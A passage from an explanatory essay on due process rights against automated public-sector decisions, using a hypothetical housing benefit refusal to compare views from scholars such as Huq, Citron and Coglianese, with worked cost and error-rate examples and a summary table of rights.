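At step 1, officials already phone 900 of these applicants. They skip 100 whose forms seem to explain the mismatch, and are wrong about two of those 100. At step 3, officials approve the refusals without phoning anyone. At step 5, no officials work on claims, so the council would have to spend another £5,000 to recruit and train someone to make the calls.

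| | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Ruth could lose | Her rent money | Her rent money | Her rent money |
| Extra calls | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals prevented | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Extra cost | £1,000 | £10,000 | £15,000 |
| Cost per wrong refusal prevented | £500 | £100 | £150 |

Ruth has a strong interest at every step, because housing benefit depends on need, as the payments in *Goldberg* did. At steps 3 and 5, the calls would prevent many mistakes for a modest sum. At step 1, a court would have less reason to order the calls, because officials already make most of them. The rest might still be worthwhile, since £500 is less than six weeks of Ruth's benefit at £90 a week.

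The official at step 3 does not change the risk of error in this example, because the council would wrongly refuse 100 people with or without the signature. The Mathews test gives almost the same answer for the two steps, but the compensation view would give different answers if it counted the signature.

The test also bears on whether a letter could replace a call. The Supreme Court accepted written replies in Eldridge's case because the important evidence came from doctors. In *Goldberg* it had considered writing a poor substitute for speaking, partly because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case. Ruth's evidence is somewhere between the two, because bank statements can show that her sister paid the money in, but an official may also have to decide whether to believe that it was not a gift. A conversation would be better than a form for deciding that.

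### Small losses and large numbers

The stakes view has trouble with small mistakes that affect many people. If software wrongly takes £40 from each of 50,000 people, they lose £2 million in total. Yet no single loss seems to justify a hearing, and few people will write a letter to recover £40.

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) makes the related criticism that the Mathews test is badly suited to weighing the high fixed cost of finding out how a system works against the benefit of correcting many decisions. If an expert charged £30,000 to examine the council's software, the fee would be far too much to spend on Ruth's claim, which is worth £4,680 a year. If the same fault had affected 3,000 tenants, the fee would come to £10 per tenant.

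A court could deal with this by adding up the losses. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court considered the cost of giving hearings to everyone in Eldridge's position, so it would be consistent to add up the benefits for everyone too. But the Court also said that procedures should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so the result depends largely on which cases it counts. People whose accounts hold someone else's money might make up 10% of the claims with a mismatch but only 1% of all claims. The two sides in *Mathews* had a similar disagreement, because reviewers had reversed either 58.6% or 3.3% of decisions, depending on which decisions one counted.

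In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) criticises the stakes view for a different reason. She finds it puzzling that legislators insist most firmly on human involvement where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care, transport and public administration. If software makes fewer mistakes than officials, a rule that reserves serious cases for officials harms the people with the most to lose. This is a good argument against requiring an official to make the first decision, but a weaker one against a strong right to object, because high stakes can also justify better testing, clearer letters and faster reviews of software's decisions.

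### The same rights wherever software has influence

Palmiotto argues that the legal idea of an automated decision does not fit most real systems, which do part of the work and leave the rest to officials, as the Dutch childcare benefits model did. Green adds that officials often fail to correct what software gives them. Together, these points suggest that Ruth should have the same rights at steps 1, 3 and 5 if software influenced the decision to refuse her.

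The influence view follows from Palmiotto's and Green's evidence, though neither proposes quite that view. Palmiotto wants to identify the rights at stake from the way officials use each system, and Green relies more on checks by institutions than on individual complaints. One practical advantage of the influence view is that Ruth would not have to prove what an official did in 36 seconds. Another is that the council would gain nothing from adding a signature. French law already treats information this way, since the duty to disclose an algorithm's contribution applies whether or not an official is involved.

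Equal rights could overload the people who review decisions. Suppose a council makes 100,000 decisions a year, all with some help from software, and the software decides 10,000 of them alone. If 5% of people ask for a full human reconsideration that takes two hours, equal rights would lead to 5,000 requests and 10,000 hours of work, enough for about six full-time officials. If the right applied only to decisions the software made alone, there would be 500 requests and 1,000 hours of work. A council that did not hire the extra staff would have to rush its reviews, and Ruth's second refusal might be as careless as the first.

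These figures overstate the problem in England, where people can already ask for a reconsideration of housing benefit decisions however the council made them. A full human review is expensive, but a template can add an explanation to every letter for almost nothing. The council could explain every decision and give a full review only to people who dispute a fact or mention something the decision left out. It would have to make this condition easy to meet, or it would exclude people who are bad at writing letters.

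What counts as influence is also hard to define. A word processor contributes to a refusal too, but nobody needs special rights against it. A workable test would be whether a different output could have changed the result or how officials handled the case. The bank match clearly passes. A risk score is harder to judge if the official claims to have ignored it.

It is also unclear why the rights should depend on software at all. An official who misreads a paper form can do just as much harm, but under the influence view the applicant gets no extra rights. If its supporters reply that this applicant should have the same rights, they are arguing for strong rights against every administrative decision.

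### Relying on ordinary administrative law

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, thinks existing law can largely cope with automation. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he describes due process requirements as pragmatic and flexible about how much explanation a decision needs. He has also compared automated systems to thermometers. An inspector who fines a company for storing food at too high a temperature must be able to rely on the thermometer, but need not explain exactly how it works. Similarly, an authority could describe in general terms what its software is meant to do and show by testing that the software does it.

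Coglianese believes critics should compare software with real officials, not perfect ones. In one office of the American disability programme, some judges granted fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%, according to figures from 2011. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai therefore advise authorities to ask whether they meet the preconditions for using a tool and whether it is likely to do better than the existing process.

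Ruth's rights in England partly support this view. Ordinary law entitles her to a statement of reasons, a reconsideration and a tribunal that can decide for itself whose money is in the account. None of these depends on a definition of automation, so the council cannot avoid them by changing its procedure, and parliament does not need to rewrite them for every new technology.

The comparison with a thermometer works for the bank data but not for the refusal. Testing could show that the software matches names to accounts correctly. But Ruth's complaint is that a name does not prove ownership, and testing the matching would not reveal that. Testing software against the old process can also miss a mistake the two share. Australian officials had averaged people's earnings by hand before Robodebt, so the software would have seemed to perform well if anyone had tested it against their work.

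Citron argues that an automated system can make a general rule and apply it to individuals at the same time, without the usual safeguards for either step. Authorities normally make general rules in a process open to the public, then apply them in proceedings where each person can argue their case. The council's rule about accounts, for example, affected every tenant, but it may never have gone before the councillors, and no tenant could argue against it before getting a refusal. Citron adds that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer system cannot be wrong, so even a proper hearing might not help Ruth. An article on The Living Library, a research digest, similarly argues that automated systems frustrate the two basic elements of due process, notice of a decision and a chance to object to it.

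Supporters of ordinary law could reply that courts can adapt it. Parkin (2012), in *Adaptable Due Process*, reads *Goldberg* and *Mathews* as creating an approach that responds to the facts, so judges could require more safeguards as conditions change. But Parkin observes that many safeguards in American benefit programmes had hardly changed in more than thirty years, although a 1996 law had given authorities powerful incentives to cut the number of recipients.

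Robodebt gives some support to both sides. Ordinary law was enough for a tribunal member to rule the averaged debts unlawful, but the department kept raising them. The view that ordinary law is sufficient is therefore more convincing about what the law forbids than about how soon an authority has to stop.

### Whether Ruth needs a human at all

A right to object can be strong without guaranteeing a human decision, since Ruth would hardly mind if software accepted her evidence. Whether she is also entitled to a human decision is a separate question, and Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that people have no such general right.

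Huq points out that people design, train and test every automated system, so a right to some human contribution would add nothing. To mean anything, the right must give people someone who takes up their case after software has classified them. To show the appeal of such a right, he cites the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because she had failed an automated background check. Nobody found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result.

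Huq objects to giving everybody access to such a person, because reviewers correct some mistakes but make others, and people with weak claims will ask for a review too. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims and 50 of the refusals are wrong. Two hundred people ask for a review, and 30 of them should have had the benefit. The reviewers correct 24 (80%) of these 30 refusals, but they also wrongly give the benefit to 34 (20%) of the other 170 people. There are now 60 wrong decisions instead of 50.

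Huq gives evidence that this can happen. After 2005, when the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, the differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some places. A study found that when probation officers changed a risk tool's results, the results became less accurate overall. Huq also expects wealth, education or social class to affect who appeals, in which case review would benefit people who already have advantages. He thinks the time would be better spent testing and correcting the system as a whole.

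The result depends heavily on how often reviewers wrongly accept weak claims. If they accepted 10% of the weak claims in the example instead of 20%, they would make 17 new mistakes and the total would fall to 43. Much of Huq's evidence, like Green's, concerns predictions, whereas Ruth's reviewer can check a fact. The two kinds of mistake may also not be equally serious. A tenant who loses her flat suffers more than a council that overpays £90 a week, although Huq is right that money paid to the wrong person could have gone to someone in need.

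Huq replies to people like Taylor that an error in one case does not by itself establish a legal or moral wrong. Criminal courts accept that they will sometimes convict an innocent person, he argues, so it matters more whether the system was flawed. This is hard to accept for a bound decision. If Ruth's savings are below the limit and she meets the other conditions, the law entitles her to housing benefit, and it makes no difference that the council's software is usually right. Criminal courts also hear appeals from people who had a fair trial.

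He adds that applicants will rarely have anything useful to tell a reviewer when the law has fixed the relevant facts in advance. In Ruth's case, the savings limit is a fixed rule, but the council still got the relevant fact wrong. The council could improve the software by asking about relatives' money, as Huq would presumably suggest, but a person or a capable program would still have to assess her answer.

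### Dignity, responsibility and unforeseen circumstances

Many people find it degrading for a machine to decide something important about them. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the idea that machines must be an improvement because people are so flawed, and argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq replies that dealing with an official can be degrading too. The official may rush or take a dislike to the applicant, who may have to discuss their failings with a stranger. He mentions Woebot, an automated therapy program that some people found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and suggests that welfare recipients might feel the same about software.

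Both sides may be right about different people. Ruth might want to explain her sister's savings to a person, while her neighbour might hate telling a stranger why his grandchildren have come to live with him. This is a reason to let people ask for a human without forcing one on everybody. Huq's argument is therefore a stronger objection to requiring officials to make every decision than to giving people an optional right to ask for one.

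Coglianese largely agrees with Huq, and thinks people may one day demand a right to machine decisions in some areas. He points to eBay's automated tool for resolving disputes. Customers who have used it are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. But unlike an eBay customer, who can shop elsewhere, Ruth cannot apply to another council for help with the same flat.

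Even so, Coglianese worries that automated government could lack empathy. He has suggested a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. Software could still decide the case, but people affected by important decisions would have somebody to listen to them and acknowledge their difficulties. This would meet part of the concern about dignity. It would not be enough for Ruth, because she would still be without her rent money if the official who listened to her could not exclude the account.

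Responsibility, one of the concerns behind Article 22 of the GDPR, is a better reason to involve a person. Huq thinks this kind of concern overlooks the reasons that people build into a system when they design it. Ferrari Zumbini even finds that automation extends an authority's responsibility, because the authority must answer for how it chose, configured and managed the system as well as for the decision. But this added responsibility helps Ruth only if somebody has a duty to look at her case and the power to correct it. That is an argument for having a person review the refusal, rather than sign it in the first place.

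The hardest cases for Huq involve circumstances nobody foresaw. Ruth's case is only partly an example, because the designers could have foreseen that some people look after relatives' money. Her neighbour's application for a Discretionary Housing Payment is a better example. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* accepts that people can respond to new arguments in ways a mechanical process cannot, although it too warns that adding human review tends to increase mistakes. Huq considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, so his argument hardly applies to the neighbour's payment.

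A council could have a language model read the neighbour's explanation and recommend an exception. If the council also let the model grant exceptions, it would have to decide how far the model could depart from the published criteria, and someone would have to be accountable for the exceptions the model refused.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. He leaves open what fair procedure, privacy and equality would require of it. This right could help 3,000 tenants with the same problem more than 3,000 separate reviews would, because one successful challenge could change the rule for all of them, but for Ruth alone it would be quicker to send her sister's bank statements to an official.

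### What each view would give Ruth

The table applies the four views to the refusal of Ruth's housing benefit claim. Under all four, she can seek internal review and appeal to the tribunal at every step, so she can state her view and contest the result. The table therefore covers only the other rights. The entries for step 4 apply if software refused her claim without passing it to an official.

The influence view cannot sensibly include a right to refuse automated treatment, because it would have to grant that right at step 1 too, leaving an official to assess the claim without the bank data.

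A dagger (†) marks an inference from the premises of a view. Entries without one reflect what its supporters propose.

| Right | Compensation view | Stakes view | Influence view | Sufficiency view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the software's part | Steps 1–5 | Steps 1–5† | Steps 1–5† | Steps 1–5, in general terms |
| Being heard before the refusal | Steps 1–3; also 4–5† | Steps 3–5; also 1–2 if officials seldom ask questions† | Steps 1–5† | Only where ordinary law requires it† |
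| Refusing automated treatment | Steps 4–5† | Steps 4–5 if she could lose her home† | None† | None |
| Human intervention after the refusal | Steps 4–5 | Steps 3–5† | Steps 1–5† | No right to a human decision, but someone to listen if the stakes are high |
| Contesting the system behind the decision | Steps 1–5 | Steps 1–5 if many people share the problem† | Steps 1–5† | Steps 1–5, through the ordinary courts† |
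| No collection of the £600 during a challenge | Steps 4–5† | Steps 1–5† | Steps 1–5† | Only where ordinary law provides for it† |
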